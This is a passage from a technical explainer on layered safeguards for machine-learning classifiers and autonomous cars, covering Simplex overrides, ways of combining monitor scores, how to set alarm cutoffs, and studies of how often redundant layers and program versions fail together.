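- the car starts in a safe state and stays below the maximum safe speed
- the sensors and brakes work
- the obstacles are standing still or moving away
- the lidar algorithm operates under the conditions for which engineers verified it.

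This guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a wrong class label that leads to a bad decision without hiding an obstacle.

The design can also stop the car unnecessarily, because it doesn't distinguish obstacles in the car's lane from those beside it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety component use the learned system's lane detection. An obstacle in the car's lane still triggers the brakes, but one in the next lane only makes the car release the accelerator.

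They tested this in a driving simulator, running each setup ten times. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

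Lane information made the safeguard much less disruptive without causing a collision. With the obstacle in the car's lane, neither safeguarded car completed its route, because each simulation ended when the car stopped. In a different simulator, the safety component sent the obstacle's location to the route planner before braking, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The simulations contained only stationary obstacles and artificial faults, so they test the override mechanism, not how often it would help on a real road. An override can also do more harm than good. In *RESCUE* (2026), acting on the alarms of robot monitors never beat leaving the robot alone in 15 comparisons. The section on running the layers covers what should happen after an alarm.

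### When the safety component depends on the learned one

Safety standards traditionally forbid a safety component from using unverified machine-learning outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* relaxes this rule for lane detection but keeps it for anything that feeds into obstacle detection.

For example, suppose the hospital's software cleans up each ultrasound image before the classifier receives it, and erases a gallstone. The classifier then reports "no finding". A simple stone detector that uses the raw image could still catch the error, but one that uses the cleaned image will miss the stone too. In the car, let f₁ be the probability that a fault in the learned obstacle detector affects the driving decision, and f₃ the probability that a fault in the earlier processing step also disables the safety component. When the processing step and the learned detector both fail, the probability of a bad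 decision is zero if the safety component is separate and f₁f₃ if it uses that step's output. If f₁ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, f₁f₃ is 45%.

Lane detection is different because the obstacle detector doesn't use its output. If the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works, the original guarantee still holds. If both fail, neither design guarantees safety, but the risk is higher when the safety component uses lane detection. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a bad decision 20% of the time, an unchecked obstacle fault does so 90% of the time, and a lane fault disables the safety component that uses lane detection half the time. When both faults occur, the risk is 20% with a separate safety component, 56% with one that uses lane detection and 92% with none.

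How much this matters depends on how often the two detectors fail together. Bansal and colleagues call them independent because neither feeds into the other, but their errors may still be statistically related. In the simulated car, a single end-to-end model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or heavy rain might affect both. The section on measuring whether the layers miss the same errors covers ways to test for this.

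### Checks on newer systems

Recent studies of other systems show the same weakness as the "keep left" example, where a wrong output satisfied every rule. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The monitors raise an alarm when the path doesn't match the reasoning. Nine of the 100 planned paths tested were unsafe, but two of those matched the reasoning, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed them. The better group of monitors also raised alarms on 18 to 38 of the 91 safe paths.

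*Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) describes a monitor that switches off parts of a satellite-image analysis when inconsistencies build up. As the researchers added more striped noise, the monitor switched off the estimate of ice and snow cover, whose average error eventually rose from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points. But they report that errors could grow without an alarm, and that an alarm didn't prove an output wrong.

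Evidence from live systems is scarcer. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a trial of an output monitor in a live system of language-model agents, which differs considerably from a classifier. The researchers fixed their measures in advance and ran the monitor for 12 days. It raised no alarms, so they could not calculate what share of its alarms were justified. Nobody found an error that it had missed. The trial shows that the monitor could run without overwhelming people with false alarms, but not that it catches errors in live use. A hospital whose output check also raised no alarms could look for missed errors by having a radiologist review a random sample of the predictions that passed.

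## Combining the layers and setting the alarm thresholds

The hospital's ultrasound classifier could now have four layers around it: a confidence score, a second model, an anomaly score and a rule about missing gallbladders. On some scans these will conflict. For example, the second model may also predict "gallstones" while the anomaly score is high. The system must still pass or reject the prediction, and the rule or model that decides is called the *adjudicator*.

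### Four adjudicators

The simplest adjudicator rejects a prediction if any layer flags it, and the strictest requires every layer to flag it. A third kind converts the layers' scores to a common scale and adds them up. The fourth is a small model trained to predict from the layers' scores whether the main classifier is wrong.

| Adjudicator | Labelled data needed to build it |
|---|---|
| Any layer objects | Correct predictions, to set each layer's cutoff |
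| All layers object | Correct predictions, to set each layer's cutoff |
| Sum of p-values | Correct predictions, to find how common each score is |
| Sum of calibrated scores | Correct and wrong predictions for each layer |
| Trained model | Many correct and wrong predictions, each with every layer's score |

Whichever adjudicator the hospital picks, it also needs examples of wrong predictions to measure how many the system catches, and these are usually scarce. If a layer rejects 30 of 1,000 correct predictions, its actual false-alarm rate is probably between about 2% and 4%. If it catches 30 of only 50 wrong predictions, its actual catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

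Suppose a classifier gets 2,000 of 100,000 inputs wrong. Layer A catches 60% of these errors and layer B catches 50%, and each falsely rejects 3% of the 98,000 correct predictions. Assume for now that the layers are independent, so B catches 50% of errors and falsely rejects 3% of correct predictions whether or not A rejects them.

Under the "any" rule, the system misses an error only if both layers miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. It accepts the 0.97² = 94.1% of correct predictions that neither layer flags. Under the "all" rule, the system catches 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of errors and falsely rejects 0.03² = 0.09% of correct predictions.

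| Rule | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A alone | 1,200 | 2,940 | 29% |
| Layer B alone | 1,000 | 2,940 | 25% |
| Any layer objects | 1,600 | about 5,800 | 22% |
| All layers object | 600 | about 90 | 87% |

If the layers tend to miss the same errors, a possibility the next section examines, the "any" rule catches fewer than 1,600 errors. Its false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the layers' rates, which is 6% here, even if the layers aren't independent. But that sum grows with every layer. Five independent layers at 3% each would falsely reject 14% of the correct predictions, or about 13,800. To keep the total at 3%, each of the five would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%.

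### Comparing at the same number of false alarms

The "any" rule caught 400 more errors than layer A, but it also raised about twice as many false alarms. Layer A would also catch more errors if the hospital loosened its cutoff. A fair comparison is therefore between the pair and a single layer whose cutoff is loosened until its false-alarm rate is also 5.9%.

How much layer A gains from this depends on how its scores are distributed. Suppose the scores for correct and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width, with the curve for wrong predictions shifted upwards. To catch 60% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 3%, layer A needs a shift of 2.13 standard deviations. The corresponding shift for layer B is 1.88. At a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, the cutoff is 1.56 standard deviations above the average score for correct predictions, and layer A catches 72% of the errors.

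The table applies the same assumptions to each adjudicator, always with about 5,800 false alarms.

| Adjudicator | Errors caught, of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Layer B alone, loosened | about 1,250 |
| Layer A alone, loosened | about 1,430 |
| Any layer objects | 1,600 |
| All layers object, both loosened | about 1,630 |
| Sum of the two scores | about 1,800 |

Layer B now catches about 170 errors that layer A misses, instead of 400. If B were an exact copy of A, it would catch no errors that A misses.

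The "any" and "all" rules perform almost equally well in this table, so most of the difference between them in the first table came from the cutoffs. To raise as many false alarms as "any", the "all" rule needs much looser cutoffs, which give each layer a false-alarm rate of 24%.

Adding the scores does best because it uses the size of each score, whereas the other two rules treat a score just above the cutoff the same as one far above it. The exact numbers depend on the assumption that the scores follow bell curves and are independent, so a hospital should repeat the comparison on its own labelled scans. The comparison also can't fully include some layers, such as a rule about missing gallbladders, which gives only a yes or a no and so has no cutoff to loosen.

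### Putting scores on a common scale

An energy of 1.17 and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 are in different units, so they can't be meaningfully added. Both can be converted to a *p-value*, the share of correct predictions in a held-out set whose score is at least as suspicious as the new one. If 20 of 1,000 correctly classified scans have an energy as low as the new scan's, the p-value is about 2%.

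A standard way to combine p-values, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, adds their logarithms. For two independent layers, let q be the product of their p-values. The combined p-value is

p = q(1 − ln q)

Suppose the hospital rejects a scan when the combined p-value is below 5.9%, which gives the same false-alarm rate as the "any" rule with a 3% threshold per layer. The system then rejects a scan with p-values of 6% and 6%, because the combined value is 2.4%, even though neither layer would raise an alarm on its own. A scan with p-values of 2% and 90% passes with a combined value of 9%, although the first layer alone would have rejected it.

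The second scan shows that when scores are summed, low alarm scores from several layers can outweigh a justified alarm from one. This matters most for output checks. If the patient has no gallbladder, the system should reject "gallstones" however ordinary the scan looks. A sensible design might therefore add up the graded scores but let a reliable rule reject a prediction by itself.

*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* describes a monitor that computes a separate p-value for each possible class by comparing the input's score for that class with the scores of calibration examples.

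P-values are computed without any wrong predictions, so they don't show how common a score is among errors. A harmlessly brightened scan, for example, can have a tiny p-value. Calibrated scores fix this by comparing how common a score is among wrong and correct predictions. If 10% of wrong predictions but only 2% of correct ones have an energy in some range, a score in that range is five times as common among errors. In the example above, the odds of an error before looking at the layers were 2,000 to 98,000, or 1 to 49. If a second layer's score is ten times as common among errors, multiplying the odds by 5 and by 10 gives 50 to 49, so the prediction is about as likely to be wrong as right. Adding the logarithms of the ratios does the same thing. The final odds give an estimated probability of error, which Chow's rule can compare directly with the cost of a rejection.

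This multiplication again assumes that the layers are independent. If both layers respond to the same blur, the system counts it twice. A trained adjudicator can learn to allow for the overlap if its training data contain enough examples.

### A trained adjudicator

SPROUT, the monitor from the first section, has an adjudicator of this kind. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, define nine measures it can use, none of which requires access to the main classifier's internals.

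| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Confidence range | The share of the input's features that fall outside their usual range |
| Highest probability | One minus the main classifier's highest probability |
| Entropy | The entropy of the main classifier's probabilities |
| Bayesian uncertainty | How uncertain a simple probabilistic classifier is about the input |
| One checker | Whether another classifier agrees, and how certain it is |
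| Several checkers | The average of the previous measure over a group of classifiers |
| Bagging | Agreement with copies of one classifier trained on different samples |
| Neighbour agreement | The share of the 19 nearest training examples that the main classifier puts in the same class |
| Reconstruction error | How badly an autoencoder rebuilds the input |

The adjudicator for tabular data is a random forest, which averages the votes of 30 decision trees. For images, it is a boosted set of 100 very small trees that uses only five of the measures: highest probability, entropy, one checker, several checkers and reconstruction error.

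An ordinary trained adjudicator needs many examples of the main classifier's errors. Khokhar and colleagues avoid this need by training the adjudicator on other datasets. Disagreement between a classifier and its checkers is a warning whether the input is network traffic or a fingerprint, so a rule learned on one task may work on another. To use SPROUT, the hospital would train the checkers and the autoencoder on its own labelled scans, then add an adjudicator already trained by someone else.

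They tested this by rotating which datasets were held out. The benchmark contains 31 tabular datasets on network attacks, fake biometric signals, hardware failures and connected devices, plus four image datasets. (One passage of the accepted manuscript gives 29 tabular datasets, but its table lists 31.) For ordinary tabular classifiers, they trained the adjudicator on 26 datasets and held out five in each of five rotations. Running nine classifiers on the 26 produced more than 13 million examples, each with its measures and a label for whether the prediction was wrong. For images, they ran six networks on the four datasets, training the adjudicator on three and testing it on the fourth in each rotation.

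The rotation may not fully separate the held-out data from the training data. In Khokhar and colleagues' example, the held-out datasets include hard-drive records from 2020, but the training group includes a combined 2017–2020 collection. That collection has 132,155 records, almost as many as the four single-year datasets combined, so it probably contains the held-out records. This doesn't affect the main results, which come from other datasets.

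SPROUT's best result, mentioned in the first section, was with logistic regression, a simple method, on the network-attack dataset SDN20. It removed every error by rejecting 22.6% of the predictions. SPROUT also cut the error rate of AlexNet, an early image network, from 16.7% to 3.3% on Food-101, a collection of food photographs, so it caught about 80% of the errors. It caught nearly all errors on CIFAR-10 with few rejections, but only a small share of the errors on photographs of flowers and on FER2013, a collection of facial expressions.

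SPROUT also has a version for classifiers that learn without labels. It cut their error rates by at least half, but it missed many errors on a dataset from an industrial control system. The checkers in this version also learn without labels, which makes them less accurate.

False alarms sometimes caused a noticeable loss of correct answers. In the 2023 version, Zoppi and colleagues applied SPROUT to a decision tree that classified 85.2% of UNSW, another network-attack dataset, correctly. SPROUT halved the tree's errors but cut the share of correct automatic answers to 80.2%. Only 60% of the rejections were real errors, and the false-alarm rate was 5.9%.

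A bigger problem is that Khokhar and colleagues compare SPROUT with the same classifier running unprotected. They don't report how many errors the classifier's highest class probability alone would have caught with the same number of false alarms, so their results don't show how much the other measures or the trained adjudicator contribute.

A checker stronger than the main classifier could also explain the perfect score on SDN20. SPROUT's checkers for tabular data include XGBoost, which is much stronger than logistic regression on many such datasets. A checker that is almost always right disagrees with the main classifier on almost exactly the inputs that the main classifier gets wrong. The system can then reject all the errors and hardly anything else, but the team could do better by using the checker's answers. Wrapping the weaker model makes sense only when the team can't replace it,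 for example because a regulator has approved that particular model.

SPROUT also takes a lot of computing. Classification took about four times as long with the version for ordinary tabular classifiers and about five times as long with the other two versions. For images, this is about as much computing as an ensemble of five networks needs, and an ensemble can correct errors as well as reject them. A hospital may have time for this on every scan, but there may not be enough time in a car. Khokhar and colleagues suggest using only the measures that are quick to compute when time is short, but warn that this may catch fewer errors.

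### Which signals SPROUT used

Tree-based adjudicators assign each signal an importance value, which roughly measures how much the signal helped the trees separate wrong predictions from correct ones during training. Each adjudicator's values add up to 1. The table groups the values that Khokhar and colleagues report.

| Signals | Ordinary tabular classifiers | Classifiers trained without labels | Images |
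|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' predictions | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Confidence scores | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Confidence range and reconstruction error | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Neighbour agreement | 0.004 | 0.03 | not used |

For images, the group of five checking networks alone accounts for 0.479, a single checking network for 0.107 and reconstruction error for 0.086. The figures for ordinary tabular classifiers match those in the 2023 paper to three decimal places, even though the training datasets differ. They were probably carried over from that paper, so they aren't independent confirmation.

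Importance figures alone don't justify buying checking networks and skipping the autoencoder, because they don't measure what would happen if the hospital removed a signal. The highest probability and the entropy rank inputs almost identically, so the trees can use either, and their importance is split between them. Removing one might not let any more errors through, despite its importance of 0.15 or more. But if reconstruction error caught 1% of all errors and nothing else caught them, its importance would be tiny, yet removing it would let those errors through.

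Khokhar and colleagues don't report an *ablation*, which would answer the question directly. For this, they would need to retrain the adjudicator without the signal, set the cutoff to keep the false-alarm rate the same, and count the errors that get through.

Their test data must also have contained few out-of-distribution inputs for the anomaly scores to detect. Each held-out dataset was new to the adjudicator, but the classifier and autoencoder had been trained on one part of it and were tested on another part with the same classes and sources. An autoencoder that flags knee scans can't help in a test without any, so its low importance would be expected even if it worked perfectly.

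It may also have worked badly. Khokhar and colleagues warn that reconstruction error can perform poorly on complex images, and the flower and food photographs are fairly complex. A test with many unfamiliar inputs would help separate the two explanations.

### Combining anomaly scores for species recognition

In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues ran a test of this kind on classifiers that identify plants and animals in photographs. They computed 19 measures for each image and trained a random forest to combine them. Many of the measures describe the image's 30 nearest neighbours among the training images, for example how far away they are or how varied their classes are. Others use the classifier's probabilities or compare its prediction with the neighbours' classes. If the classifier predicts a bird but the neighbours are mostly plants, that is a stronger warning than confusion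 between two related birds, because birds and plants are far apart in the tree of life.

COOD tested three classifiers. One sorts European wildlife into eight broad groups, one identifies 972 species and other groups of Norwegian vertebrates, and one identifies the 8,142 species in the iNaturalist 2018 collection. For a fair comparison, the table gives the share of images rejected at the same false-alarm rate, 1%. COOD reports misclassified images in two groups, which the table combines, weighted by the number of images in each.

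| Classifier | Images that it should reject | Highest probability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad groups | Objects and scenes without organisms | 19% | 86% |
| Broad groups | Misclassified wildlife | 20% | 27% |
| Norwegian vertebrates | Objects and scenes without organisms | 55% | 95% |
| Norwegian vertebrates | Other Norwegian organisms | 58% | 91% |
| Norwegian vertebrates | Vertebrates from elsewhere | 29% | 66% |
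| Norwegian vertebrates | Misclassified vertebrates | 21% | 25% |
| iNaturalist | Objects and scenes without organisms | 54% | 83% |
| iNaturalist | Misclassified organisms | 11% | 11% |

The combined score was far better on unfamiliar images, including foreign vertebrates that resemble the Norwegian ones. Measures that were weak on their own sometimes contributed a lot to the combined score, and different measures mattered for different kinds of image. This supports the suspicion that SPROUT's test was too narrow for judging anomaly scores.

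The combined score gave little or no gain on misclassified images of known classes. Most of the possible gain came from confident mistakes, in which the classifier gave a probability above 80% to a class far from the true one. For the broad groups, the highest probability caught none of these mistakes and the combined score caught 23%. One helpful measure was the probability the classifier had given to the true classes of the nearest training images. A low value means the classifier did poorly on similar training images.

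*SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (2025) reports a similar limit for a detector that can use several layers of the main network. For the models and datasets it tested, the network's output layer was the most useful for finding errors, and information from earlier layers didn't necessarily help.

Hogeweg and colleagues also found that the labels on the adjudicator's training examples matter a great deal. The natural labels for an anomaly detector are "familiar" and "unfamiliar", but these put misclassified familiar images in the group that should pass. With these labels, the random forest for the broad groups rejected 87.4% of the unfamiliar images and 7.6% of the misclassified familiar ones. When they trained it to separate correct predictions from everything else, it rejected 86.5% and 27.4%, respectively. The forest therefore caught more than three times as many ordinary errors after the change, while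 its rejection rate for unfamiliar images fell by less than one percentage point.

The gains on unfamiliar images would probably be smaller in a deployed system. Hogeweg and colleagues trained the random forest on 80% of each collection and tested it on the rest, so its training data included unfamiliar images from the same sources as the test images. A hospital can't collect examples of every kind of unusual scan it will receive, which also affects the choice of cutoff.

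### Setting cutoffs without knowing the threat

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied which data a team should use to choose a cutoff. They used four scores (highest probability, Energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box) with two networks and three image collections, for 24 monitors in all. Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time: three sets of unknown classes, three kinds of altered image and three attacks. Before each test, they chose the cutoff on one of four tuning sets:

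- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the coming threat
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

They then measured performance on a separate mix of ordinary images and examples of the expected threat. A rejection counted as correct when the classifier's prediction was wrong, whether or not the input was unusual.

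To choose a cutoff, the team sorts the tuning examples by score, tries a cutoff at every position and keeps the one that does best on some measure. That measure needs to be chosen with care. Dang and colleagues first used F1, the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of rejections that are real errors. In 116 of 864 trials, the resulting cutoff rejected every image in the test. This can happen when errors are too common in the tuning set. If 80% of the examples are errors, rejecting everything catches all of them and is right 80% of the time, for an F1 of 0.89.

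They tried two remedies. One duplicated examples from the rarer group until the tuning set was roughly balanced. The other replaced F1 with the *g-mean*:

g = √(share of errors caught × share of correct predictions passed)

A monitor that rejects every prediction has a g-mean of zero because it passes no correct ones. The balanced F1 led to stricter monitors than the g-mean did, and these caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

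Cutoffs worked best when the tuning set included the threats the system later faced. This casts some doubt on published results that use the same kinds of unusual input for tuning and testing, because a deployed system's developers may not have examples of those threats in advance. Without such examples, tuning on ordinary images alone, using the g-mean, worked best.

Adding the other eight threats didn't improve on this, and with the g-mean it made the cutoffs worse. It also made the results worse when the tuning set already included the threat used in the test. Dang and colleagues examined one case and found that mixing the threats had spread the scores out. Some altered images scored as very unusual even though the network classified them correctly, while some attacks caused errors but scored as normal. A cutoff that suited this mixture was wrong for the single threat in the test.

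The finding is an average over many monitors, tested on small images with one threat at a time. It is still a reason not to fill a tuning set with random internet pictures. If the hospital expects a particular change, such as a new scanner, it should collect scans from that scanner and add only those. Dang and colleagues suggest that narrow groups of related threats might also work, but they didn't test this.

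The g-mean is a reasonable way to compare tuning sets, but it can be a poor target for a working system because it doesn't account for how rare errors are. For layer A in the example at the start of this section, with the same bell curves, the cutoff with the highest g-mean catches about 1,710 of the 2,000 errors but also rejects about 14,000 correct predictions. That is about eight false alarms for every error caught, which few radiology departments would accept.

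Fixing the false-alarm rate at 5%, a common practice, avoids this, but it did worse than the g-mean cutoffs on both F1 and g-mean in Dang and colleagues' tests. However, many of the predictions in those tests were wrong, which makes a loose cutoff look better than it would in a system where only 2% are wrong.

It is better to base the thresholds on what the system can tolerate. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy* picks a point on the risk-coverage curve that meets the application's requirements for error rate and how often the system must answer. In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, clinicians set the reliability they require. The method then uses the hospital's own past cases to divide the range of scores into zones, and the clinicians adopt a formal policy for each zone before the system sorts new cases.

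With several layers, the hospital has to divide its tolerance for false alarms among them. If it can accept a total rate of 3%, it could allot all of it to layer A and catch 60% of the errors. Under the same assumptions as before, allotting about 1.5% to each layer and rejecting when either raises an alarm would catch 69%. An equal split isn't always best, so the hospital should try different pairs of cutoffs on one set of labelled scans and then measure the best pair on another, because results on the first set will overstate how well that pair works.

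## Measuring whether the layers miss the same errors

The catch rates in the previous section hold only if the layers are independent. If two layers tend to miss the same errors, the second catches fewer of the errors that get past the first than its own miss rate suggests. Testing each layer alone won't show this, so the hospital has to run both on the same wrong predictions and count how many both miss.

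### From separate miss rates to a joint one

People usually justify adding layers by multiplying their miss rates. If one layer misses 10% of wrong predictions and a second also misses 10%, only 1% should get past both. James Reason's Swiss cheese model, popular in aviation and healthcare, pictures each layer as a slice of cheese whose holes are its weaknesses, with an accident happening only when the holes in every slice line up. Multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer if the layers miss errors independently of each other.

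For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the two layers' misses. Each layer gets a 1 for every wrong prediction it misses and a 0 for every one it catches, and r is the correlation between the two resulting columns. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two layers.

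When both layers miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

| Correlation r | Joint miss rate | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At an r of 0.4, 4.6 times as many errors get past both layers as we would expect from multiplying their miss rates. The second layer is still useful because it catches more than half of the errors the first one misses.

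A second layer that misses many of the same errors as the first may be hardly more useful than loosening the first layer's cutoff. In the previous section's example, layers A and B missed 40% and 50% of 2,000 errors. Rejecting a prediction when either layer flagged it caught 1,600 of them, about 170 more than layer A alone would catch with its cutoff loosened to give the same number of false alarms. If the layers' misses are correlated at r = 0.4, the pair catches only about 1,400. If their false alarms are also correlated at 0.4, the pair's total false alarms fall from about 5,800 to about 4,650. Layer A alone would catch about 1,360 errors at that lower number of false alarms, so adding B catches fewer than 50 more.

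The same r can mean different things for different pairs of layers. If one layer misses 10% of errors and another misses 50%, the joint miss rate can't exceed 10%, and r can't exceed 0.33. At that maximum, the weaker layer catches nothing that the better one misses, even though an r of 0.33 may look like a modest overlap. It is therefore safer to report the joint miss rate alongside r.

Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often three layers all miss the same error. Suppose each layer misses 10% of errors and r is zero for every pair. Multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.1%, but the joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0% to 1%. It is 1% if the errors that get past any two layers also get past the third. With more than two layers, the hospital needs to count the errors that all of them miss.

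### Why separately built layers fail together

Some errors are hard for every layer to catch. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 wrong predictions, 100 of them on blurred scans. Each of two layers misses 55% of the errors on blurred scans and 5% of the other 900, so each misses 100 errors, or 10%. Even if the layers' misses are independent within each group, both layers will miss about 30 of the errors on blurred scans and about 2 of the others. Their joint miss rate is about 3.3%, rather than the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

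Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule for computer programs in the 1980s. Let θ be the probability that a layer built in a certain way misses a particular error. For two layers built separately in that way,

joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all errors are equally hard to catch. With any realistic mix of errors, the layers together will miss a larger share than the product of their individual miss rates.

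Littlewood and Miller extended this to layers built in two different ways, each with its own θ. The covariance between θ₁ and θ₂ then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the second layer in the example tended to miss a different 100 errors, on sharp scans, the expected number of joint misses would be 7.5 in 1,000, fewer than the 10 that multiplication gives. This is a good theoretical reason to combine different kinds of layer, such as an ensemble and an output check, but it helps only if the layers tend to miss different errors.

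Layers may also fail from a shared cause, which engineers call *common-cause failure*. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because one type of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In the hospital, a damaged probe could mislead every layer that uses the image. Shared training labels and shared internal features, discussed in earlier sections, are two more examples. A rule that uses only the patient's record avoids these causes, but it depends on the record being right.

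Engineers often describe common-cause failure with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the other components too. If each of two components fails 1% of the time and the beta factor is 10%, both fail about 0.1% of the time. Multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes the failures are independent, would give 0.01%.

Multiplying failure rates works better for parts that wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that redundancy can make hardware much more reliable when parts wear out independently, but that this doesn't automatically hold for design mistakes. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes from the start, and two separately written programs may share some.

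### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and compares their outputs, often using the majority's answer. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs' results differed. Similarly, a layer can reject a prediction when a checker disagrees with the main classifier.

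In their 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote programs for part of an imaginary missile-defence system and agreed not to discuss their work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. Each also had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, and 27 did.

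Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

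The shared mistakes were often subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form at one of the points. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at an end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

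Different backgrounds didn't prevent the programmers from making the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every shared mistake appeared in programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several mistakes with others.

About half of the mistakes Knight and Leveson found were in two or more programs. One explanation they suggest is that compilers and testing tend to remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Similarly, if the hospital tunes each of the classifier's layers until it catches the obvious errors, the remaining misses may be mostly hard cases, which the layers are more likely to share.

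The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had not claimed that the method never works, only that it may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

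### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agents running a total of 23 language models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

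Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The gap was much larger within each programming language. The 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, when about 3 were expected.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie nearly in a line, this circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs from different agents and in different languages made this mistake, often failing on the same inputs.

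Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and used the majority's answer.

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million | 387 | 131 |
| No failures at all | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

The average overstates how well voting worked against shared mistakes. One very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and discarding it would have lowered the average for single programs to 173. Voting protected the groups from that program because the other two members could outvote it, but when two members shared the geometric mistake, they outvoted the correct one.

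Choosing a better source of programs could have worked even better. All 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent passed the full million tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much majority voting still helps when solutions' failures are correlated. The researchers used 12 language models to write solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. They then compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if the solutions failed independently.

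Single solutions had an average reliability of 0.88, which rose to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of the expected improvement, respectively. When all the versions came from the same model, the shares fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little, but changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions.

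Shared failures were also more common on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. A hospital that measures overlap only on typical errors could therefore underestimate it for rare, difficult scans.

### Object detectors that share mistakes

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) looked for shared mistakes in networks that find objects in road scenes. They used 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a simulated car. The errors included objects a detector missed and objects it reported by mistake.

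*Coverage* is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and *certainty* is the share that all of them get right. One minus coverage is the share that every detector gets wrong. High coverage doesn't guarantee a good combined answer, because the system may be unable to identify which detector is right. Coverage matters more directly for a safeguard, because a safeguard can reject a result when the detectors disagree.

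These measures can also be used to estimate r. For two detectors, the error rates add up to (1 − coverage) + (1 − certainty), because that sum counts shared errors twice and all others once. The detectors FCOS and SSD had a coverage of 92.9% and a certainty of 67.8%, so both were wrong on 7.1% of objects, and their error rates add up to 39.3%, an average of 19.6%. If their errors were independent and they were equally accurate, both would be wrong on about 3.9% of objects.

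The table repeats this calculation for other pairs, again assuming that the two members of each pair are equally accurate. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n are detectors from the same family.

| Pair | Both wrong | If independent | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n with two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 3.8% | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 4.1% | 0.71 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.41 |
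| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.20 |

Detectors with different architectures shared far fewer errors than those from the same family. Giving the same network a slightly different view of the input was as ineffective at reducing shared errors as using another network from the same family.

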